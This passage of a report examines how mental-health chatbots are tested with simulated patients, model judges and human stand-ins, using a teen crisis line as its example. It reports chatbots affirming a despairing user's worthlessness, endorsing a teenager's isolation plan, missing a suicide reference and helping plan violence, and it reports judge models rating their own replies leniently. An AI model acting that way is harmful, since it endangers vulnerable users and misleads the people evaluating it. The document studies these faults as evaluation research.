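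The other control was a US government booklet about drinking, which the simulated patients read in instalments. It led to 489 harmful events, compared with 217 for ChatGPT with almost no instructions. ChatGPT with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, an established way of helping people change a habit, led to 362, a warning that professional-sounding instructions can make an assistant worse. But the booklet's result is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the simulator exaggerates the harm of having nobody to talk to than that a booklet does over twice as much damage as a chatbot.

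The transcripts are better evidence than the totals. A popular "Psychologist" character on the site Character.AI kept extending a despairing patient's metaphors until it was agreeing that the patient was worthless. No therapist should write those replies, whatever the patient would have done next.

### Why risk was easier to simulate than openness

Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to judge each simulated user's suicide risk and openness from the conversation alone. Their ratings matched the intended risk 71.6% of the time but the intended openness only 36.5% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 25% of the time for risk, which had four levels, and about 33% for openness, which had three. The instruction to be open or guarded therefore apparently made little difference to how open the simulated users seemed.

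The study does not establish a cause, but some are plausible. A model can express risk mostly by stating facts, such as past attempts or current thoughts, but it has to show openness through its behavior over many turns. To play a guarded user, it must withhold something it knows, then perhaps reveal part of it at the right moment. This is harder for language models because they are heavily trained to answer questions. Openness also depends on the chatbot, since a simulated user with the same instructions will seem more forthcoming if the chatbot asks good questions.

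When clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's openness differed from what was intended, they rated the user as more open in 51.3% of cases and less open in the rest. This suggests that the simulated users were not simply too talkative. They may instead have drifted towards the middle of the openness scale, where clinicians placed 45% of them. Some of the mismatch may also come from the clinicians, who could not see what a user had held back. When they misjudged a user's risk, they nearly always rated it lower than intended, which is consistent with some users having hidden it well.

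This matters because guarded users are the hardest to protect. Suppose the charity runs 30 conversations with simulated teenagers who are meant to be guarded, but 20 of them speak openly. If the assistant spots danger in 95% of open conversations and 50% of guarded ones, it will spot danger in 19 + 5 = 24 of the 30. The charity would then report a success rate of 80% for guarded teenagers, when the true rate is 50%.

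Mock and colleagues dealt with this by having another model check whether each simulated teenager had been as open as planned. If not, the simulator could try again up to three times. They also revealed facts in stages instead of letting the simulator decide when to mention them. The charity could copy both methods, then have clinicians rate how open a sample of the simulated users were and report results by the level of openness the clinicians found.

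### What the judge needs to know

Kempermann and colleagues' evaluator rated the same answers as much less safe when told how vulnerable the user was, and including the details that users were likely to mention closed only part of the gap. A judge that reads only the conversation will therefore pass some replies that are unsafe for the user, such as telling the 15-year-old to talk to her parents about the exam.

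Giving the judge her profile may teach the assistant to treat all fathers as violent, if the charity marks down every reply that is wrong only because of a fact nobody mentioned. The charity should ask for two scores, one based on the conversation alone and one that takes the profile into account. When only the second score is low, a clinician can look for a question the assistant should have asked, such as how things are at home.

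The VERA-MH judge does not see the user's profile. If the user says nothing that suggests a risk of suicide, the judge marks the conversation "not relevant", and the main percentages leave it out. This can reward a chatbot for failing to ask about risk. Suppose two assistants each talk to the 90 at-risk personas. The first draws some sign of risk from all 90 and responds well to 76 of them, or 84%. The second talks only about homework with 30 of them, so those conversations are left out, and it responds well to 54 of the remaining 60, or 90%. The second assistant gets the higher percentage even though it responded well to 22 fewer personas.

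Belli and colleagues report the "not relevant" share separately, so a careful reader could catch this. Only 10 of the 100 personas have no risk, so the first assistant's share would be 10% and the second's 40%. The charity should treat a share well above 10% as a sign that the assistant failed to find out about risks that were present.

### How far to trust the judges

Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between a model judge and the clinicians' majority view. This is good agreement, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together on the rubric. They still disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

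The four model judges in that study caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that a majority of clinicians placed in the most harmful category. If the charity relied on the judge alone, it could miss about one in five of the worst faults.

In SIM-VAIL, doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with each other's. The judge was about as reliable as another doctor, but that is a low standard because the doctors agreed so weakly. Only ten of the 27 doctors reported a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

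Mock and colleagues' judge matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of cases. Most of these cases concerned only whether a safety rule applied to the conversation, and most rules plainly did not. The judge and the clinicians both rated the reply in only 58 cases, and their agreement on those was 0.66 on the scale that Bentley and colleagues used.

The choice of judge can also favour a particular chatbot. SIM-VAIL found that models scored their own replies as less concerning than other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result in SIM-VAIL, an average of 1.02, when Anthropic models played the user and the judge. With an OpenAI model in both roles, its average rose to 1.9, which was still low. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the judge in SAFE-Teen and one of the 18 chatbots tested, so its results there deserve some caution.

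### What realism ratings are worth

Developers often defend simulated users by reporting that clinicians found them realistic, but the ratings depend a good deal on how much of a conversation the clinicians read. SIM-VAIL's doctors rated single exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians read whole conversations and rated the users' way of communicating 2.89. Their main complaint was repetition, which doesn't show up in a single exchange. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they already said, which seems to help.

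Steenstra and colleagues' simulated patients scored 3.77, though one evaluator compared a patient's lines to "a dramatic Disney movie". The patients also filled in standard psychiatric questionnaires, and their answers closely matched their assigned levels of hopelessness and other states. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model had those levels in its instructions, whereas real patients have no assigned levels. The match shows that the model can answer consistently.

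The developers are fairly open about these limits. Belli and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the realism ratings because there is no agreed benchmark for a realistic conversation with a chatbot. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, but people tend to be much more direct with chatbots. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked their simulated teenagers' messages. A clinician may be convinced by slang that a real 14-year-old would find unnatural. Comparing simulated users with real ones is a stronger check.

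### What a pass and a fail permit

A failure shows that the assistant can produce a dangerous reply. Once a clinician has read the conversation and agreed with the judge, the charity has enough reason to withhold the assistant and fix it, even if the simulated teenager was slightly unrealistic. If an assistant abandons correct advice because a poorly simulated user wrote "it's probably nothing", it may well do the same when a real person writes it.

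A failure rate is much harder to use. Clinicians based SAFE-Teen's scenarios on real cases, common patterns in their practice or plausible inventions, not on a random sample of teenagers' chats, and a chatbot failed a scenario if it went wrong in any of the matched versions. The 52% failure rate therefore does not mean that chatbots fail half of all teenagers with indirect signs of suicide risk. SIM-VAIL calls its results a "risk floor", meaning that real users will bring problems the test did not include. This is reasonable for the range of problems but not for how often they occur, because the simulated users were trying to cause them.

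A passing result applies only to the kinds of users, languages and conversation lengths tested, and only to the version of the assistant tested. VERA-MH is in English, and its personas mostly reflect life in the United States. Running more conversations with the same personas makes the result more precise but does not extend it to other kinds of users. Steenstra and colleagues showed that 30 pairings per therapist were enough for stable averages, but they say this does not prove an AI "categorically safe".

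A pass gives the charity good reason to let people try the assistant under supervision, but not to go further. The charity should also check that the test included the charity's own worst case. VERA-MH treats each conversation separately, so it would not include a girl who gets reasonable advice on Monday, follows it, and comes back on Thursday. The charity would have to write that test itself, with the same simulated girl in both conversations and her father's reaction in between.

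## Checking whether simulated users predict real ones

Passing a test with simulated teenagers is informative only if real teenagers behave similarly. The clinicians who rated the realism of the simulated users in SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH could judge whether a message was plausible, but not how often real users would send it or what those users would have written if the chatbot had answered differently.

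### Four questions about a simulator

A developer can check a simulator by asking about four things:

- **Looks.** Could a reader tell a simulated conversation from a real one?
- **Levels and spread.** Do simulated users do things as often as real users (*level fidelity*), and do they differ from one another as much?
- **Reactions.** When the assistant behaves differently, do simulated users change their behaviour as real users would (*effect fidelity*)?
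- **Prediction.** Do an assistant's results with simulated users predict its results with people?

A simulator can do well on looks and still fail on prediction. Return to the assistant that could ask a girl outright whether she is safe at home (the direct version) or ask about her day first (the gentle version). The rates for real teenagers are the same invented ones as before, but the simulator is different:

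| | Real teenagers | Simulated teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that clinicians find realistic | 90% | 90% |
| Teenagers in danger who tell the direct version | 40% | 55% |
| Teenagers in danger who tell the gentle version | 60% | 45% |
| Average of the two versions | 50% | 50% |

If the charity relied on the simulated teenagers, it would release the direct version, and 20 fewer of every 100 real teenagers in danger would tell the assistant. This would happen even though the simulated teenagers look real and, on average, reveal danger exactly as often as real ones.

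The simulator's rate is 15 points too high for the direct version and 15 points too low for the gentle one. Its error about the effect of switching to the gentle version is the difference between those two errors:

(45 − 60) − (55 − 40) = −30 points.

If the simulator had been 15 points too high for both versions, the errors would have cancelled out and the charity would have chosen correctly. A simulator can therefore predict the difference between two versions correctly even when its estimate for each one is wrong. An accurate average across the versions doesn't guarantee that the predicted difference is right.

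### Looking real

People can usually tell when a general model is playing a user, at least when they can compare it with a real user. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators read two dialogues based on the same user profile and picked the one with the human. They were right more than 98% of the time when the other user was a general model, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was a simulator trained for the purpose. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people mistook a trained simulator's chat messages for the human ones 57% of the time.

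Developers can train a simulator to look real, so looking real is weak evidence of anything else. Measures of realism also disagree. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that leading general models imitated people's writing style more closely than its own trained simulator did. However, a model judge had more trouble telling the trained simulator from people, though it was still correct about 89% of the time. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared virtual patients with people acting as patients with breathing problems. The models reproduced the medical content fairly well but differed from the people in style and emotion, and models that did well on one measure often did worse on others.

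Expert checks tend to be small and narrow. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each message. Every message could pass this check even if the simulated patients never said something that a third of real patients say.

Experts learn more by questioning the simulated patients directly. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts held 60 interviews with them. The experts flagged at least one error in 16 of the 30 interviews where the model had only the raw case notes, and in 4 of the 30 where it had a structured profile. This is a good way to remove obvious mistakes, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show the simulations are equivalent to real patients.

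### Varying as much as real patients

Two people can be equally depressed but have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and lose interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests whether simulated patients differ in this way. The researchers had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires while playing patients, then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score.

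One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression and scores each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The researchers measured variety at a given total, t, by picking two respondents at random and adding up the differences between their answers:

D(t) = E[ |X₁ − X′₁| + … + |X₉ − X′₉| ].

Here X and X′ are the two people's answers, and E means the average over many such pairs. On a three-symptom questionnaire, for example, people who answer (3, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3) have the same total but differ by 6. Two people who both answer (2, 2, 2) also have that total but differ by 0.

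The simulated patients were much more like the second pair. Depending on the model and the questionnaire, they varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same totals. Among people with PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, while the models did so at most 4.5% of the time. In at least 99% of their responses, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms, usually at a middling level.

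People pretending to be ill don't necessarily produce this pattern. In a separate study that the researchers reanalysed, 39 uninjured students imagined faking an injury to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" to symptoms of trauma about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same totals. The highest ratio for any model was 0.37. The human sample was small, but it suggests that people are better than models at picking which symptoms to leave out.

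*The Average Patient* explains the uniformity with an information budget. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model's answers vary by chance:

H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + Σₖ H(answer k | persona).

H measures variety in bits, and I measures how much information from the persona shows up in the answers. If the persona specifies only one of four levels of severity, it can add at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of variety to the answers. Chance adds little, because a model given the same severity tends to give similar answers.

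Longer personas should help, but only if the extra detail affects the symptoms. When tested on 400 published client descriptions, which could carry up to 8.6 bits of information, the models gave distinct sets of answers for only 43% to 68% of them, compared with 97% to 98% among real respondents with the same totals. The problem remained with larger models, with written reasoning, and when the model was told that people with the same severity differ.

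Simulated patients who are too alike can hide a serious fault in an assistant. The researchers tested an AI interviewer that identifies patients' symptoms. When the simulated patients had real people's symptom profiles, the interviewer correctly judged 96% to 98% of the symptoms, compared with 81% for a crude rule that assumes every symptom is present. When the simulated patients were given only a severity level, they had nearly every symptom, so the test could not distinguish the interviewer from the crude rule. The charity could likewise fail to notice that its assistant assumes every unhappy teenager has also stopped eating.

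Giving a model a real person's questionnaire answers as private background restored half to two-thirds of the missing variety in interviews. This is easy to do, since the charity could take profiles from an anonymous survey of teenagers without exposing anyone to its assistant. But a questionnaire records only which symptoms someone has, not how she would bring them up.

Simulated patients also write too much and change too predictably during a conversation. *PSI-Bench* compared 14 combinations of model and simulation method with its acted and crowdsourced conversations about depression. The human speakers wrote 18 words per message on average, while the simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the humans were still going over the same problem. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn and soon sounded positive.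 Tests with them therefore rarely show how an assistant responds to somebody who feels no better after a long conversation.

Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of conversations from simulators at least four places apart in the benchmark's ranking, and the majority preferred the one from the higher-ranked simulator about 92% of the time. The benchmark therefore measures something professionals recognise, although it may still favour simulators that resemble actors. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model beat a 120-billion-parameter one from the same family with both simulation methods.

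### Reacting to what the assistant says

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) measured effect fidelity directly. Huang took WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had either challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Simulators read each conversation through ChatGPT's reply and wrote the user's next message. A model judge then classified each real or simulated message as pushback if it disputed what ChatGPT had said or insisted on the user's position.

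| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

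Real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna did not. Huang calls the simulator's difference minus the real users' difference the *stance gap*. Luna's stance gap is about −12 points. The other simulators were closer to real users in this respect. Sonnet and Opus pushed back far too often overall, so they had poor level fidelity but reasonable effect fidelity. The three Claude models wrote replies for only 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less certain.

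Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if another model judged the position correct and 58% if that model judged it wrong. For real users, the rates were 7% and 12%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and ChatGPT agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

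This could hide a serious fault for people with psychosis. Suppose an assistant agrees with a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him. If the simulated man then points out that he has no evidence, the conversation recovers without the assistant correcting its mistake. A real man with that delusion would be more likely to keep talking as if it were true.

The size of Luna's gap depends on what counts as pushback. Luna often responded to a challenge with "I meant ...", and about half of the replies like this that Huang had checked were really insistence. Counting a realistic share of them as pushback shrinks the gap to between −5 and −8 points, and counting all of them removes it. The gap is also less certain because the judge came from the same company as Luna and ChatGPT had not challenged users at random. Luna's tendency to fact-check its own character is a more robust finding,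 and it remains when the "I meant ..." replies are counted as disagreement.

Huang tried two fixes. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Instructing it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, did make it more sensitive. However, Luna still disputed most challenges it judged wrong, so it may have been following the instruction without reasoning like the user.

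### Why realism doesn't guarantee correct effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether a simulator that gives more realistic answers also reacts more realistically. They used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person saw one of 11 messages about climate change, or none, then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported and did a task that measured their willingness to act. Li and Ji asked three small models to predict each person's responses from a profile.

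On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as simple regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But when Li and Ji used the predictions to estimate the effect of each message, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by just over 4. Across countries, the correlation between error in predicting individuals and error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

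The setup that best predicts individuals may be worse at estimating effects. Li and Ji got the best predictions for individuals by adding answers from similar people to the models' instructions, but this made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8 points to 44.

One cause seems to be that the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Belief in climate change had a correlation with action of only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the instructions. Similarly, a simulated teenager may tell an assistant everything as soon as she says she trusts it, while a real one may trust it and still not mention her father.

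The models were small and fairly old, nobody had fine-tuned them for this purpose, and climate surveys are very different from crisis chats. The size of the errors is therefore weak evidence about the charity's simulator. But a developer still has to measure effects separately, because realistic answers don't show that a simulator predicts them correctly.

### A medical test with and without real people

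*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on the same medical task. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each of 1,298 British adults took the role of the patient in up to two scenarios. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home.

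When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

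In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the user had left out something important. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

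Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model and ran 300 more conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and assistant. The simulated users were too successful, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They were also too uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right course of action in 26 of the 30 combinations.

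The researchers used regressions to check whether scenarios that were easy for simulated users were also easy for people. A coefficient of 1 would mean that people's accuracy rises by ten points when simulated users' accuracy rises by ten points, and a coefficient of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Assistant | Choosing what to do | Naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
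| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The coefficients for choosing what to do slightly understate how well the simulator predicts people. Its scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, while people's were less extreme, so the coefficient would be below 1 even if both groups found the same scenarios difficult. This difference can't explain the coefficients for naming conditions, which are about zero or negative. Each estimate is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide.

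All three assistants date from 2024, and the researchers collected the human data between August and October that year. Newer assistants may be better at getting the facts from people, and newer simulators may be better at withholding them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users will do better. The participants were also reading about an illness instead of suffering from it. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe it carefully.

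### Measuring the gap in customer service

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison in a less sensitive setting. The researchers had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as changing a flight, all with the same AI agent. They then gave the tasks to 31 simulators and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the people.

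The score is the average of six parts. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how users share information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's value, M, with the human value, H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth part compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent. The sixth uses *calibration error*, which measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated users is from its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, took the gap in each group, and averaged the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks:

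calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |simulated success − human success|.

Grouping tasks by difficulty keeps opposite errors from cancelling out. Suppose the success rate on 60 easy tasks is 90% with simulated users and 80% with real people, while on 40 hard tasks it is 40% with simulated users and 50% with real people. The overall rates of 70% and 68% look close, but the calibration error is 10 points because the rates differ by 10 points in each group.

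The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 for similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 for similarity to one another. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators made the agent's task easier by volunteering information and writing in full sentences. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the task was to return an air purifier, GPT-4o finished in three turns and the human customer took eight.

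The separate parts of the score are more informative than the total. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but its calibration error was the lowest of any simulator at 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher total score but also a higher calibration error, 11.9 points. A developer who picked the simulator that most resembled people would not have picked the one that best predicted the agent's success, although the difference between these two is within the margin of error.

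Zhou and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to be less cooperative, reveal information gradually and show frustration. On a set of 50 tasks, it became more like people in some ways and less like them in others. Its total score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Average results can also hide groups that the simulator represents badly. *Lost in Simulation* used similar shopping tasks and a GPT-4o simulator. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, so a single simulated success rate can't match both. The charity should expect a similar problem if teenagers who write in a dialect or a second language have more trouble being understood.

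### What simulators are still good for

A simulator whose scores are all wrong might still rank assistants correctly. Overall, the simulated participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment ranked the models as real people did, and Li and Ji think simulated effects can help developers choose which designs to try on people. But Suh and colleagues' role-played simulator gave two assistants almost equal scores even though people clearly preferred one.

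Agreement between simulators isn't enough to show that they predict real users. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that swapping one simulated patient for another changed an AI doctor's diagnostic accuracy by no more than two percentage points. This makes it less likely that one model's quirks produced the result, but the simulated patients may all share the same quirks. The choice of simulator matters more in other settings. In *Lost in Simulation*, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated users' rankings of assistants are probably most reliable when the assistants differ in what they know, such as which medicines are dangerous together, and least reliable when they differ in how well they get people to talk.

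There is a better case for using simulators to find faults, since one plausible conversation can expose a dangerous reply. But simulated users may miss whole kinds of failure. When Mittal and colleagues' simulated users ended a conversation early, it was usually because they were satisfied, so they would reveal little about people who give up.

*Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. It attributes 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of the human ones. Most of the human failures began with the user, who had misunderstood something or done only part of the task. A developer who relied on simulated users would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused people.

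Training simulators on real users' messages is the most promising improvement. It produced better practice partners in Suh and colleagues' experiment, and it can make simulated users very hard to tell from real ones. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) bring the approach closer to health care in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their patient simulator controls medical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately, so a developer could make a simulated patient more frightened without changing the symptoms.

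However, the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. They were small and had trouble following complicated tasks, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Recorded messages may also teach a simulator the wrong effects. Suppose volunteers on the text line ask outright about violence mainly when a teenager already seems close to telling them. A simulator trained on those chats could overestimate how well asking outright works, because the volunteers chose when to ask. Randomly varying whether they ask would correct this, but adding more chats of the same kind wouldn't.

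### Checking a simulator with a small consented sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators and repeating a smaller, varied set with people. The charity could do this with 120 teenagers who have agreed to take part, with a volunteer approving every reply. If a review board won't yet allow that, adults who used to text the line could take their place, but the result would then apply to a simulator of adults.

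1. The charity chooses a decision that the simulator is supposed to inform, such as whether to use the direct or the gentle version. Clinicians must consider both versions acceptable. The charity also writes down what result would count against the simulator.

2. It checks that the simulated users react at all. Li and Ji suggest altering what a simulated person reads and seeing whether the responses change sensibly. The charity could replace a kind reply with a cold one. If the simulated teenager reveals just as much, the charity can reject the simulator without using anyone's time. A sensible reaction is only a reason to continue, since it may still be the wrong size.

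3. It keeps the data for building the simulator apart from the data for checking it. Donated chats can supply opening messages and typical lengths, and surveys can supply symptom profiles. The 120 participants should be different people.

4. It runs the simulator on both versions and records the predictions before any participant starts. Otherwise it will be tempting to adjust the simulator until it agrees with them.

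5. It randomly assigns 60 participants to each version. Few of them will have a violent parent, so the charity needs a more common kind of disclosure, such as a worry that the participant had not planned to mention. A private questionnaire afterwards can ask whether there was such a worry and whether it came up. Simulated users need a similar worry in their profiles.

6. It compares spread, reactions and results separately. For spread, it can check how much message length, mood and the number of problems vary, and whether people leave early. For reactions, suppose all 120 had a worry to reveal, and 60% told the gentle version and 40% the direct one. The effect is 20 points, with a 95% margin of

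   1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.175,

   or 17.5 points either way. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 37.5 points. A simulator that predicted −10 has failed, but the sample can't tell whether a prediction of 10 or 30 is better. If only half of the participants had a worry to reveal, the margin would grow to about 25 points.

7. It looks at the results for different groups, such as those who write in a second language. A group of 15 is too small for a reliable percentage, so people should also read its conversations and note anything that the simulated users never did.

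8. It limits the simulator to the uses that the check supports. A simulator that predicted the effect of a gentler opening may be useful for comparing other openings, but it has not earned the same trust for delusions or for conversations that continue over several weeks. The charity should repeat the check when it changes the simulator, or when the assistant starts behaving in ways that the participants never saw.

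## Testing with people who stand in for the intended users

The charity can also ask real people to try its assistant before any distressed teenager does. These stand-ins misread replies, lose patience and make typing mistakes without being told to, which simulated users rarely do. But adult volunteers differ from a frightened 15-year-old, and other kinds of stand-in differ from her in other ways.

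### Seven kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained actors | Live conversation, with the same case for every version of the assistant | The illness, real fear and much of the variety among patients |
| Clinicians playing patients | Medically accurate symptoms and risks | A patient's ignorance of which details matter |
| Healthy people with a written scenario | Everyday wording and ordinary confusion | Fear, impaired judgement and any real stake in the answer |
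| Adults posing as teenagers | The assistant's treatment of somebody who gives a young age | Age-typical language and a teenager's dependence on adults |
| People who have recovered | Memories of the condition and of what helped | Present distress, and everyone who didn't recover |
| Carers | Knowledge of how the person behaves from day to day | The person's own thoughts, and whatever the carer doesn't know |
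| Less severely affected members of the group | The right age, language and kind of problem | The worst states, in which errors may do the most harm |

Medical researchers often use actors in place of patients, as Google did in early studies of AMIE. In *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, family doctors tried new diagnostic software in consultations with actors. The researchers point out that the actors had all been patients at some time but did not have the complaint they were describing, so their opinions of the consultation might differ from a real patient's.

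*Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) compared how 36 Swedish cattle vets spoke with actors and with real clients. Half the vets had trained in motivational interviewing before the recordings. Each vet had three telephone consultations with actors playing farm staff and also recorded visits to real farms. The vets scored lower with real clients for empathy, partnership and encouraging clients to talk about change. The researchers had to use a lower threshold for real clients when sorting the vets into skill groups. "Moderate" skill required an average above 3 out of 5 for empathy and partnership with real clients, compared with above 3.5 with actors.

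However, the vets ranked in a similar order in both settings, and those in the top group with actors got real farmers to talk more about changing than untrained vets did. Actors may therefore show the charity which of two versions is better while making both look too good. The ranking may not always hold, though. Bard and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of clinicians' scores with simulated and real patients, which found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 in one and about 0.4 on average in the other. Their own comparison is also flawed because the actors telephoned, while the real consultations took place on farms.

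Some of the gap may come from the professionals, who know when they are talking to an actor and may exaggerate their empathy. According to *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, researchers sometimes avoid this by adding actors to a doctor's list without telling the doctor which patients are actors. The charity can do the same by having actors text its ordinary number, although a language model might still recognise an artificial script. Scripted patients also vary less than real ones, according to the same article. This makes versions of the assistant easier to compare but hides failures that happen only with unusual users.

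**Clinicians and other adults posing as teenagers.** In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), one investigator from a children's hospital posed as adolescents in crisis in conversations with 25 chatbots. The cases, adapted from medical teaching material, involved suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. They judged 83% of the conversations with general assistants clinically appropriate, but only 22% of those with companion chatbots. General assistants recognised the need for further care 90% of the time, and companions 40%. These gaps are large enough that they would probably remain even if the investigator didn't portray teenagers realistically. The exact percentages are less certain, since they depend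 on three scripts and one person, who knew which symptoms mattered.

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support two bad ideas from each teenager. The chatbots did so in 19 of the 60 cases. None supported a boy with mania in his wish to try cocaine, but nine supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact. Three supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising it as a reference to suicide.

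Clark also found that four of the chatbots asked users to confirm that they were at least 18, then carried on when the character gave a much younger age. An adult can test for this fault as well as a child can. But the endorsement rate of 32% doesn't show how often these chatbots fail real teenagers. Clark chose proposals that any competent clinician should oppose, praised the chatbots for being helpful and pressed them for a clear answer. A teenager might give up after two messages or keep returning for weeks.

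News organisations and campaigners have used the same method. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* (2026) describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which researchers posing as 13-year-old boys found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violence. The test produced good evidence of a fault without involving a child.

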